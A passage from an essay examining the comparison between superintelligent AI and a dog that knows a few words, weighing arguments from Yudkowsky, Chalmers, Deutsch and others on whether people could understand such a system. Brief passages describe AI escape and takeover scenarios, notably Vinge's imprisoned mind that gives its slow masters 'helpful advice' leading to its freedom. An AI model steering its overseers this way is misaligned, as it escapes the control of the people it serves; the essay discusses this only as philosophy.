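# Intelligence gaps between superhuman AI and people, and the comparison with a dog that knows a few words

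## The comparison with dogs and the terms it needs

An intelligence gap is a difference in ability between two minds so large that, on some accounts, it limits what the weaker mind can understand of the stronger one. The idea comes up mostly in discussions of superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains of interest. People disagree about whether humans could have any real dealings with such a system, or whether it would be as far beyond them as they are beyond their pets.

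A dog can learn to respond to a few words, such as its name, "sit" and "walk". But it can't understand its owner taking out a mortgage, because it has no concept of money, debt, interest, legal ownership or a date twenty-five years away. Some dogs are much cleverer than others, but the cleverest is no closer to understanding the mortgage than the dullest. People who use this comparison suggest that a superintelligence might have projects as far beyond human understanding as a mortgage is beyond a dog's, and that a great physicist might be no closer to understanding them than anyone else.

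How much real dogs understand is an empirical question. The comparison would still hold if some dog knew hundreds of words, as long as nobody could teach that dog what a mortgage is.

### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison with dogs is older than the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler made it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, published in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. According to the historical account *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Butler noticed that machines had developed much faster than animals or plants and were gaining more and more power to regulate themselves. He concluded that people were making their own successors, and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He repeated the line in his 1872 satirical novel *Erewhon*, which describes people who accept this future calmly because they think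 humans would go on existing and would probably be better off. So the first version of the comparison was about whether people or machines would rank higher, and how kindly the higher would treat the lower.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. The definition sets aside the differences between people by comparing the machine with the cleverest of them. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones again, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but he added the condition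 that it be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. That condition only helps if people can understand and use what the machine tells them, so Good was assuming that a machine far more intelligent than people could explain at least this one subject to them.

The remark that people quote most often today comes from Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, in an interview with the journalist Anthony Liversidge that *Omni* magazine ran in August 1987. In the version in *Profile of Claude Shannon* (Liversidge, 1987), Liversidge asked whether Shannon could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, very easily. He saw no limit to the capability of machines, expected them to get better than we are, and could picture a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans".

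The popular version has a second half, in which Shannon is rooting for the machines. He did say that, but earlier in the conversation, when Liversidge asked whether it depressed him that chess computers were getting so strong. Within a week of Shannon's death, an email in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine* (Fehlinger, 2001) had combined the two answers. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*, from August 2026, also combines them. Its headline calls the remark a warning, but its text treats it as a picture of companionship. Companionship is the better reading, because Shannon made the dog comparison in answer to a question about friendship. It also fits what he thought a couple of years later. According to Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, which draws on a visit in 1989, he believed machines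 could think but doubted that they "would take over".

Shannon may have had Butler's dog in mind. His *Computers and Automata* (1953), published decades before the interview, opens with *Erewhon* and calls its chapters on machines "disturbingly prophetic", but nothing in the interview confirms the link.

Butler wrote about domestication and Shannon about friendship, and neither was discussing comprehension. A dog can be a friend without understanding anything its owner does at a desk. The claim that even very able people could not understand a superintelligence comes from other writers, including the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

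### Which kind of superintelligence the comparison needs

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Most people now use the wording from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which refers to "virtually all domains of interest". Both versions exclude a program that is unbeatable at chess but can do nothing else, and neither specifies how far above people a system has to be. People might still be able to understand a system that meets the definition if it were explained patiently, so the comparison with dogs needs more than the claim that superintelligence is possible.

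*Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, though it need not be faster or better at the things humans can do.

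A mind that thought much faster than ours would be hard to talk to. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom imagines a mind running at ten thousand times human speed while a friend drops a teacup. It could watch the cup sink towards the carpet, order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap before the cup landed. At a million times human speed, a mind could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A person who took one minute to answer would keep the ten-thousandfold mind waiting for nearly a week of its own time. But each step in its thinking would be one that a human mind could also take, so a person with a record of it could follow any stretch they had time for. The dog's trouble with the mortgage is different, because a dog would still not understand the contract after studying it for ten thousand years.

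The collective form doesn't match the comparison with a dog either. *Superintelligence 5* mentions companies, governments and academic fields as the nearest things we have to collective intelligences. Probably nobody understands the whole of a large company, but each part has somebody who understands it and can usually explain it to a newcomer.

That leaves quality. *Quality superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Bostrom's idea as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". The meaning of "qualitatively" is somewhat unclear. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom explains it by analogy with the difference between other animals and humans, or between humans with and without certain cognitive capabilities. The comparison with dogs depends on this form of superintelligence, but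 the argument can become circular. If we understand quality superintelligence by thinking of animals and people, the concept cannot also be independent evidence that AI will differ from people as people differ from animals. Some critics go further and doubt that quality superintelligence involves anything beyond speed and memory.

Showing that people could understand a fast or collective system is also less reassuring than it seems. In Bostrom's terms, the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at as it stands, but have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could in time build the others. If quality superintelligence is possible, a system that starts out only fast might later become superintelligent in quality too.

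### The argument in steps

Taken out of the picture of the dog and its owner, the argument runs like this:

1. Ability extends far above the human level, and AI systems could get there.
2. People differ little from one another compared with the distance between any of them and such a system.
3. Across a large enough gap explanation fails: nothing the stronger mind could say or show would bring the weaker one to understand.
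4. So even the most capable people could not interact meaningfully with such a system.

For the first premise, supporters point to Good's intelligence explosion and to hardware. *Superintelligence 5* cites Bostrom's figures that components can be ten million times faster than neurons and signals about two million times faster than the brain's, with no skull to limit the size of the whole. Software can also be copied and edited, unlike a brain. Bostrom argued in 2009 that however long it takes to build machines of roughly human-level intelligence, the step from there to superintelligence is likely to be much quicker. If he is right, AI would be roughly equal to people only briefly. Still, most of the hardware advantages are in speed and size, so they support the first two forms of superintelligence well but the third only indirectly. The guide grants that nobody knows how intelligent a biological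 or synthetic system can be, but holds that synthetic systems could be much more intelligent than biological ones.

The second premise carries the conclusion from ordinary people to exceptional ones. Suppose one could write a typical person's ability as *m*, the most capable person's as *h* and the system's as *s*, and suppose that explanation fails whenever the gap is larger than some threshold *T*. The typical person is lost if *s* − *m* is greater than *T*. For the most capable person the gap is smaller:

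*s* − *h* = (*s* − *m*) − (*h* − *m*)

The second premise amounts to the claim that *h* − *m* is tiny compared with *s* − *m*, so subtracting the first from the second hardly changes it. The genius is therefore past the threshold too, unless the typical person was only just past it.

The calculation assumes a single scale that gives each mind a number, so that any two minds can be ranked. It also assumes that the differences between those numbers are meaningful, which a ranking alone cannot establish. The finishing order of a race, for example, does not show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. Speed can be measured in this way, so "ten times as fast" has a clear meaning. But *Superintelligence 5* notes that it is not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a factor. The calculation is therefore weakest for quality, the one form of superintelligence the comparison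 depends on. Critics who hold that minds cannot be ranked on one scale focus on this weakness.

The dog comparison supports the third premise by giving an everyday example of explanation failing. The failure has to be a real inability, one that teaching cannot fix. A first-year student cannot follow a research paper in mathematics, but some years of teaching may well change that, so this is not the relevant kind of gap. With the dog, teaching stops helping very early, but the example doesn't show why. The distance between dogs and people may simply be too great, in which case a still greater distance between us and an AI should have the same effect on us. Or dogs may lack something specific that people have, such as language with a grammar, and a mind that has it may face no further barrier of that kind. If the second explanation is right, one could accept everything said about the dog and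 the mortgage and still reject the premise. This leaves room for the other main reply, that human understanding has no ceiling.

### Four things "meaningfully interact" can mean

The last line of the argument depends on a vague phrase that can mean at least four things, some of which the dog can already do.

The least demanding sense of communication is exchanging messages. The dog barks at the door, the owner says "walk", and each responds to the other. Shannon's information theory deals only with this sense, since it measures a message in bits regardless of its meaning. Liversidge likens the communications engineer to a truck driver who cares about delivering sealed packing cases but not about what is in them. A superintelligence could presumably write plain English whenever that was useful to it. If exchanging messages is enough, the dog is a counterexample to the conclusion.

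Understanding a system's reasons means grasping why it gives a particular answer or takes a particular action. A dog learns that the vet's needle hurts but never learns what a vaccine is for. Such understanding comes in degrees. A patient may follow only the outline of a surgeon's reasoning, which is often enough to decide whether to have the operation. The third premise is about understanding in this sense, and this is the sense in which the conclusion follows if the premises hold.

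Checking a result means telling whether an answer is right without having been able to find it. Someone might need a long time to find two whole numbers, both larger than one, that multiply to 1,022,117. Given 1,009 and 1,013, they can confirm the answer by long multiplication in about a minute, without knowing how it was found. A dog can also check a few things, such as whether there is food in its bowl, but it could never tell a good mortgage from a bad one. How much people could check therefore depends on what kind of result the system produces. The third premise is that explanation fails across a wide gap, so the claim that checking also fails needs a separate argument.

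The fourth sense is influencing what the other does. Good's hope of keeping the machine under control is a strong form of it, and a dog whining by the door until somebody fetches the lead is a weak one. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares us to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves. It argues that our fate would likewise depend on what a superintelligence did. Gorillas are probably nearer to us in ability than dogs are, yet a dog can get a person to go out on a wet night without understanding anything about the person's job or weekend plans. The size of the gap therefore doesn't explain why dogs have more influence over us than gorillas do.

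## The case that even the most capable people could not follow a superintelligence

### A dog that thinks faster

Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) distinguishes two ways in which a machine could outdo people. A machine with "weak superhumanity" would have a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, which Bostrom later called a speed superintelligence. One with "strong superhumanity" would be more than a faster human mind. Vinge admitted that it's hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like, but he illustrated the difference with a dog. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living."

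Speeding up a dog's mind presumably wouldn't let it understand a mortgage. Running a mind a million times faster gets it a million times sooner to each thought it could have reached with unlimited time, but it doesn't add any new ones. If a dog's mind could never reach the concept of debt, a faster version of the same mind couldn't either. Vinge remarked that the result might be different if somebody "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind before speeding it up. So on his account the dog is limited by the design of its mind, which makes the gap one of kind.

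The test is mostly fair to the dog, even though human insight took many generations of people talking to one another, and a person who lived for a thousand years without language or teachers might not get far either. Dogs have lived among human teachers for thousands of years and still know nothing about interest rates.

A bigger problem is that the example is only about dogs. Whether people are in the same position depends on whether a superintelligence's thoughts lie outside the human *R*, and we can't learn that from dogs. In *Satori Before Singularity*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan asks about people directly. He imagines human-level minds living far faster than real time in a virtual utopia, with no competition for food, energy or raw materials, and asks whether a more-than-human AI could pass whatever limit their progress had. He answers with a "qualified yes", but nobody can run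 the experiment, so this is a philosophical judgement about what human minds lack.

Vinge thought that even weak superhumanity would be dangerous. He imagined a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of its own time, the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. This only works if the masters understand the advice well enough to follow it, so the stronger mind wins here even though the two sides can still talk to each other.

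When Vinge described strongly superhuman minds, he wrote more about their organisation than their intelligence. They would exchange information far faster than speech or writing allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. A person might understand every sentence from such a being and still not know whether one mind or a thousand had produced it. That would make the being hard to deal with, but the dog has a different problem, because it can't understand what a mortgage is.

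### Chimpanzees and long division

Tyson, in *Cosmic Perspective*, compares people with chimpanzees, which are much closer relatives than dogs. He wants to deflate human self-importance and doesn't discuss AI. He points out that chimpanzees differ from us genetically "in only trifling ways", yet primatologists will never get one to learn the multiplication table. He then imagines a life-form whose brainpower is to ours as ours is to a chimpanzee's. Its toddlers would learn multivariable calculus, and its schoolchildren would bring home our most complex theorems for their parents to put on the refrigerator. Even the physicist Stephen Hawking would seem only slightly more clever than other humans to its scholars, who would study him because he could do astrophysics in his head.

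Tyson reasons that if small genetic differences account for our vast lead in intelligence, the lead may not be so vast. This inference is weak because the effect of a genetic change depends on what the changed stretch of DNA does. Similarly, deleting one character can stop a computer program from running, while deleting pages of comments does nothing. A slight change to the instructions for brain growth could produce a much bigger brain. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes human brains as broadly similar to chimpanzee brains but three to four times larger. A small genetic difference is therefore compatible with either a small or an enormous mental difference.

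Tyson's facts support the argument better without his inference. If a small biological change was enough to let schoolchildren learn long division, which no chimpanzee can, another change of the same size might make it possible to learn things that no person can. But if the size of the change doesn't predict the size of the effect, the next change might also do very little. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a small change can create this kind of gap, but not how often that happens.

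Tyson's examples are also odd, because his life-forms only do things that people already do, though earlier and more easily. Hawking could have understood the toddlers' calculus homework. The story implies that the adults work on things Hawking couldn't have understood, but Tyson gives no example, and it's hard to see how he could give one.

### Einstein and the village idiot

The picture most people in this debate have in mind comes from Yudkowsky's May 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He describes the everyday scale of intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He says people find this scale natural because they deal socially only with other people. On the scale he prefers, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, with the two humans almost touching, and the line continues to the right.

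Yudkowsky's main reason is that the two humans have the same kind of brain. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences that made Einstein a genius were only "engine tweaks". Evolution, he adds, adapted people to hunt deer and argue over shares of the meat, and did nothing to prepare them for scientific research. He compares Einstein's achievement in doing physics with such a brain to building the fastest car ever made entirely out of Jello. He also complains that some people think as if humans had always existed and always would, although the universe is 13.7 billion years old and *Homo sapiens* only about a hundred thousand.

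Yudkowsky claims that *h* − *m*, the earlier notation for the distance from a typical person to the most capable one, is tiny compared with the distance from either to a superintelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed when he saw the diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit, and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, and attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had grown up reading about imaginary minds far greater than Einstein's.

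They may have been measuring different things. Yudkowsky is probably right if the scale shows how alike two brains are in design. But if it shows what a mind can work out, Einstein, who discovered general relativity, is a long way from someone who could never follow it. The second scale is the relevant one here, because the argument about superintelligence is about what people can understand, and similarity of design is only indirect evidence of that. Game ratings, which record how players perform, give more direct evidence of how widely people differ.

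Even as evidence about design, the list of brain parts is weaker than it looks, because chimpanzees have all three parts too. The differences between us and chimpanzees must be in finer details of size and wiring, which Yudkowsky doesn't measure. He is right that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot, but this is evidence about chimpanzees, not about the gap between the two people. Someone who knows no Chinese can't tell a great Chinese poem from a shopping list, even though the two are very different.

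Yudkowsky fills the right-hand end of his scale with examples such as the planet-sized "Jupiter Brain" and Deep Thought, the computer in Douglas Adams's novels. He says that reasoning from them is the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence, though he still thinks science fiction helps people imagine minds beyond the human range. It may well do so, but the diagram is not evidence of how far the line continues.

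### As far above us as we are above mice

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Because the definition starts from the most intelligent person, the gap is at least as large for everyone else. If a mouse can understand nothing of what the most intelligent human is doing, it's natural to conclude that this human would understand nothing of what AI++ is doing.

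But "as far beyond" has no clear meaning without a unit. Suppose some test gives the mouse 1 point and the most intelligent person 100. The person is 99 points ahead, so AI++ would need 199 points, about twice the person's score, to be as far ahead again. Now suppose someone replaces every score with its base-ten logarithm, which keeps every mind in the same order. The mouse gets 0 and the person gets 2, so AI++ would need 4. That is 10,000 points on the original test, a hundred times the person's score.

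Chalmers writes that if his argument for superintelligence succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore considers only measures that fit our intuitions well enough. He also suggests defining superintelligence, which he calls AI++, as some fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times.

Neither remedy helps much with the comparison with animals. People have intuitions about who is cleverer than whom, but few would claim to know whether the step from mouse to human is bigger than the step from human to some imagined machine. A fixed multiple only makes sense on a scale with a real zero. For example, 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10, as converting the two temperatures to Fahrenheit (68 and 50) shows. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial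 Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) borrows Chalmers's definition and grants that it requires a rigorously defined scale. Pereira thinks such a scale should be achievable but doesn't provide one.

Chalmers also gives a version of his argument that doesn't assume there is a single thing called intelligence. It starts with a capacity *G*, such as programming ability, such that a system with more *G* can build systems with proportionately more *G*. It then adds a second capacity *H* that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning. *G* "loosely tracks" *H* if, for any level of *H*, every system of the relevant type with enough *G* exceeds that level. So if *G* loosely tracks *H* and keeps growing, *H* eventually exceeds any given level.

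The growth has to continue, however. If each generation of systems is 10 per cent better than the one before, *G* passes a hundred times its starting value after 49 generations. Chalmers also considers improvements that halve with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, in which case *G* never gets more than about 21 per cent above its starting value. He calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument, though he finds steady or even accelerating growth more plausible.

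On this version, one of the capacities that *G* tracks might be the ability to explain things to people, which would weaken the claim that explanation must fail. A more capable system would be further above us but also a better teacher, so it might be able to explain its reasons across a gap that was too wide for its predecessor. Supporters of the claim can reply that people are much better than dogs at training dogs, yet no trainer has ever got a dog to understand debt. Good teaching can only bring a pupil to thoughts that are already in its *R*. Whether a superintelligence could explain its reasons to us therefore depends on what is in the human *R*, which we can't learn by measuring the system's ability.

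### Room above the human brain

There can be a large gap above us only if human ability is well below the maximum that physics allows. Chalmers thinks it probably is, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach or come close to an upper limit on intelligence. A LessWrong discussion, *Why do people think humans are stupid*, includes a related argument. Our slightly less intelligent ancestors never built a civilisation in millions of years, so the first species to build one was probably only just intelligent enough. If so, we are close to the minimum needed for civilisation, and we have no reason to think we are close to the maximum.

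The brain also has specific physical limits that a machine could avoid. Bostrom mentions its slow signals and the skull. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an e-book on the intelligence explosion, adds that a human head has to fit through a birth canal and that the body has to feed the brain. The brain also can't quickly do any calculation that needs more than about a hundred steps in sequence, so it does many things in parallel.

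Yudkowsky and Soares make a cautious estimate of speed in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page from the companion to their book. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If it took a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike, a billion operations a second would still be enough for a million spikes a second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. They offer this as an illustration of what existing hardware physically allows, not a prediction about how many transistors it would take to simulate a neuron. They add that AIs could go without sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences.

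Most of Yudkowsky and Soares's list, like Bostrom's hardware figures, is about speed and number. They say the list comes before any improvement in the quality of an AI's thinking, and speed and copying don't show how large that improvement could be.

Working memory may be the best link between a mind's hardware and the quality of its thought. Yudkowsky notes in *My Childhood Role Model* that people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. A mind that could hold ten thousand items at once might see directly how they fit together, while a person has to consider them a few at a time. Pencil and paper partly make up for this limit, so a twelve-year-old can multiply numbers of any length. But writing the items down doesn't make the whole pattern visible, and someone might check every line of a very long argument and still not understand why it works. It's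 unclear whether this amounts to a difference in kind, because people often learn to treat many items as one, as when readers recognize a word without noticing its letters.

Douglas Fox argues in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* that physics may leave the human brain little room to evolve much greater powers of thought. A LessWrong summary of the article points out that these limits apply to brains that evolve from neurons, not to machines built from other materials. If Fox is right, evolution won't raise human intelligence much further but machines can still surpass it, so the gap would be harder to close.

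### What Yudkowsky and Soares claimed in 2025

Yudkowsky's 2008 diagram put every mind on one line. By 2025 he and Soares no longer defended that. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* they answer no, and grant that greater intelligence may run into bottlenecks and may not always bring greater power. But they point out that humans far outclass chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either. They call the difference a "clear and qualitative gap" and think another could open between AI and people.

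This is a better argument than the diagram because it doesn't require a unit, only that people be clearly superior to chimpanzees across the things that matter, and they are. But without a scale, we can't calculate that Einstein's lead over the village idiot is too small to matter. The claim about the most capable people then needs separate support, and the most obvious candidate is the shared design of human brains.

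*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* defines superhuman AI as clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and finding out what is true, though it might be only mildly better and still lose at a few tasks. It defines superintelligent AI as AI that neither individuals nor groups of people can compete with in any practically important domain. These definitions are mostly about whether people can compete with the AI, and being unable to compete doesn't by itself mean being unable to understand. For example, a chess grandmaster can explain many of their moves to a beginner who has no chance of beating them.

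*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of the book, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. The charge has some merit here, because if superintelligence means AI that people can't compete with, it's true by definition that they can't, and the question is whether anyone can build it. Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued, in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, that a forest fire burns you whether or not you understand the chemistry. That is a fair answer about danger, but it doesn't help settle whether people could follow a superintelligence, because nobody can say whether a gap is too wide for explanation without some idea of what the gap consists of.

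Yudkowsky and Soares are more optimistic about human understanding than the comparison with dogs suggests, since a dog will never understand how human intelligence works. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* presents intelligence as a natural phenomenon that science has only begun to study. To say that people will never understand it, they argue, is like saying that scientists a million years from now will know little more about it than we did in 2025. But knowing how a mind works is different from following what it is doing. An engineer may understand exactly how a chess program chooses its moves and still have no idea why it has just given up a rook.

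### Whether one gap is evidence of another

All these arguments start from the gap between people and other animals, but the essay *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that this gap may come mostly from language. On this view, humans may have an inborn ability to use complex language, as the linguist Noam Chomsky believes, and otherwise be only about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates. Language lets people exchange complicated ideas and build up knowledge over generations, which might be enough to explain cities and spacecraft. If so, a mind that already has language can't gain as much by taking that step again, and AI might produce "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

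The essay is openly speculative and offers little evidence. The author first mentions children who grew up among animals and seemed no better than animals at solving problems, but commenters reply that such stories are poorly documented. The best-known case of a child without language is Genie, who spent her first thirteen years in isolation. She also suffered severe abuse, so nobody can tell how much of her difficulty came from the lack of language.

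Other commenters accept that language made the difference but argue that AI would still pull far ahead. Teaching a student everything an expert knows takes years and often fails, while a computer could copy the expert's mind directly and perhaps merge it with others. One commenter argues that running a genius at 10,000 times normal speed on 10,000 processors would in effect produce a god. The author agrees that AIs with these advantages would probably end up with most of the power on Earth unless somebody kept them in check. But these are advantages of speed and number. A person could in principle follow any one of the geniuses, and the author thinks this would make overseeing them more realistic.

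A stronger reply is that we probably have a primitive version of whatever gave humans their advantage, since a species with a better version would have taken over the world sooner. Human language is slow and ambiguous, and people constantly misunderstand one another. Something might be to language as language is to barking, and there's no obvious reason to rule out this second gap. But a better version of language might only be a faster and more precise way of saying things that people could still say at greater length.

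Supporters could also argue that nature seems to have produced a series of gaps, since chimpanzees can do things that mice can't, and mice can do things that worms can't. But in each case the weaker animal has no language with a grammar, so nobody could have explained anything complicated to it anyway. Bostrom's other comparison, between people with and without particular cognitive capacities, is closer to what the argument needs because both sides may be able to talk. However, it concerns capacities that only some people lack, while the argument is about something that everyone lacks. It remains in dispute whether a mind with language can learn anything that someone can explain.

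## The case that people can understand anything that can be explained

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that with enough time and memory a person can understand anything that any other being can. If he is right, a superintelligence might think faster and remember more than we do, but it would have no thoughts that we couldn't follow. A person and the most advanced machine would have the same *R*, the set of thoughts a mind could reach with unlimited time.

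### From computers to people

Deutsch's argument has a hardware part and a software part. He explained the hardware part to the writer Sam Harris in *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016). Harris had suggested that a superintelligent alien might have no more success teaching us than Deutsch would have teaching quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch replied that an explanation is a form of information, and that physical objects can process information in only one basic way, by computation. With the right program and enough time and memory, an ordinary computer can carry out any transformation of information. Deutsch thinks the same is true of brains, which would mean that a brain, a laptop and an alien's computer can all perform the same computations.

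On this view, only a few things could stop a chicken from understanding explanations as people do. Its neurons are about as fast as ours, but it certainly has too little memory, and it lacks the knowledge it would need to start learning, such as how to acquire a language. Deutsch guesses that a chimpanzee does have enough memory, and that future surgery on individual neurons could in principle give it the missing knowledge and make it a person.

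The alien might still have an explanation too big for a human brain to hold. Deutsch answers that people have been adding to their memory and speed for thousands of years with writing, computers, and language, which lets many people work on one problem. If a brain holds a hundred gigabytes and the explanation takes up a terabyte, we can store the rest elsewhere or one day enlarge the brain.

Universal hardware does nothing without a program. Deutsch also claims that people run a program for creating explanations, and that this program is general too. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes his book, where he writes that the abilities involved seem to have arrived "in one jump to universality". He knows of no plausible argument that they come in different levels, so he tentatively assumes they don't. This guess about human evolution is a much weaker basis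 than the theorem behind the hardware claim.

Like Yudkowsky, Deutsch puts Einstein and the village idiot close together, but he draws the opposite conclusion because he thinks both are already above the only threshold that matters. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and can't reliably find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said yes. He thought the cause had to be software because so many people were affected, and he compared them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs. Deutsch suggested that parents might be responding to some unidentified trait the twins share.

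That is possible, but there seems little reason to prefer an unknown trait to the ordinary explanation that genes affect how well brains work. Deutsch's argument doesn't depend on such a trait anyway. For biological reasons, people could differ in memory and some could think much more slowly than others, yet all could still be universal explainers.

### The theorem about universal machines

The theorem comes from Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936). Turing described a machine with a finite table of rules and a paper tape that never runs out. At each step it reads one symbol, looks up the rule for that symbol and its current state, writes a symbol, moves along the tape and goes into a new state. He showed that one machine of this type, the universal machine, can imitate all the others. Its tape starts with the other machine's table of rules, followed by that machine's input. The universal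 machine repeatedly finds the rule that applies, makes the change and records the new state. It may need many steps for each step of the machine it is imitating, but it gets the same answer.

The tape is essential. A finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and no tape, can't do some simple things. Suppose one with ten states has to check that a row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets. If it is given rows of one to eleven opening brackets in turn, at least two of the eleven rows must leave it in the same state, because it has only ten. Say these are the rows of four and nine. From then on it responds to both in the same way, so if it accepts four closing brackets after four opening ones, it will also accept four after nine. A machine with a tape can write down the count. Adding a second tape or a longer table of rules makes some calculations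 quicker but doesn't make any new ones possible.

So computing machines do have a highest level, if no physical device can compute anything that Turing's machines can't. Most computer scientists believe that no device can, though this isn't a theorem.

One commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that a brain has finite memory, which strictly makes it a finite automaton with an enormous number of states. Another replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it. The reply works for storage, since a person with a pencil and plenty of paper can use the paper as a Turing machine uses its tape. But more paper wouldn't help with the first commenter's other concern, that because we can't wipe and reload our brains, some built-in way of thinking might restrict us permanently.

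### History in slow motion

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the same theorem against the comparison with dogs. He was reviewing Ray Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with superintelligent machines by about 2045. Aaronson accepted that such machines were physically possible, but had "real trouble" with the idea that we would understand them no better than dogs understand us. He likened it to the mistaken expectation that some machines are as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata. He thought a being that thought ten thousand times faster than we do would be impressive, but that we could still understand its history by "playing it in extreme slow motion".

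Aaronson claims less than Deutsch, since he offers no theory of explanation and doesn't say that people are universal explainers. He uses the ceiling on computation as an analogy to show that an intuition about endless higher levels can be wrong. When a commenter, Anna Salamon, asked how strong he thought the analogy was, he answered "Not all that strong", though perhaps stronger than she had suggested. He also guessed that human-level AI was centuries away, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

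Salamon objected that the theorem proves too much. A person with pen and paper can imitate a universal machine, but a mouse probably can too. She mentioned Rule 110, which works on a row of cells that each contain a 0 or a 1. At every step a cell becomes 1, unless it and both its neighbours are 1, or it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0. There are only eight patterns to learn, and mathematicians have proved that a long enough row can carry out any computation. A trainer could show a mouse three cells at a time, let it press one of two levers, and record the result. After an immense number of presses, the mouse would have worked out the monthly payments on a mortgage, but it would understand mortgages no better than the dog does.

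Aaronson replied that he wasn't sure anybody could get a rat to do this in an interesting sense. He thought people are different because you can give them an arbitrary program to follow. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what people can learn, and it no longer follows from the theorem.

### Following the steps without understanding them

People, like the mouse, can simulate a process without understanding it. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that with endless paper and time he could probably compute a particular value of the Ackermann function, which is easy to define but grows so fast that even small inputs give enormous numbers. He would follow the rules correctly but have no sense of what the result meant. Another commenter thinks he could have learned the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic in kindergarten without knowing why he was doing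 them, and that if he had forgotten a step, he couldn't have worked it out again.

Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. But Einstein used the pencil to keep track of his work, and the important results ended up in his head, where he could think about them further. If everything stays on the paper and the person only applies the rules, it's hard to say they have understood anything. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point by imagining a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following written instructions.

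Deutsch treats being a universal explainer as something more than having a universal computer for a brain, so the theorem doesn't establish his conclusion. It implies that some program would understand the alien's explanation and that our hardware, if enlarged enough, could run that program. It doesn't follow that the program we are running now could turn into that one by listening to the alien.

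Deutsch thinks a chimpanzee's brain could hold a human mind, yet nobody could put one there by talking to it. If surgery on neurons is allowed, chimpanzees can understand anything too, and Vinge's "cleverly rewired" dog is no longer so different from us. If it isn't, Deutsch has to show that people would never need it, which the theorem can't do because it applies equally to people and chimpanzees.

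### An explanation of a billion words

Suppose people never need surgery, and a superintelligence explains one of its plans in a billion words of clear English. At 250 words a minute, reading it would take four million minutes, or about 7.6 years without pausing. Someone reading eight hours a day would need nearly 23 years, and would have forgotten most of the beginning by the end. A trillion words would take 7,600 years of continuous reading.

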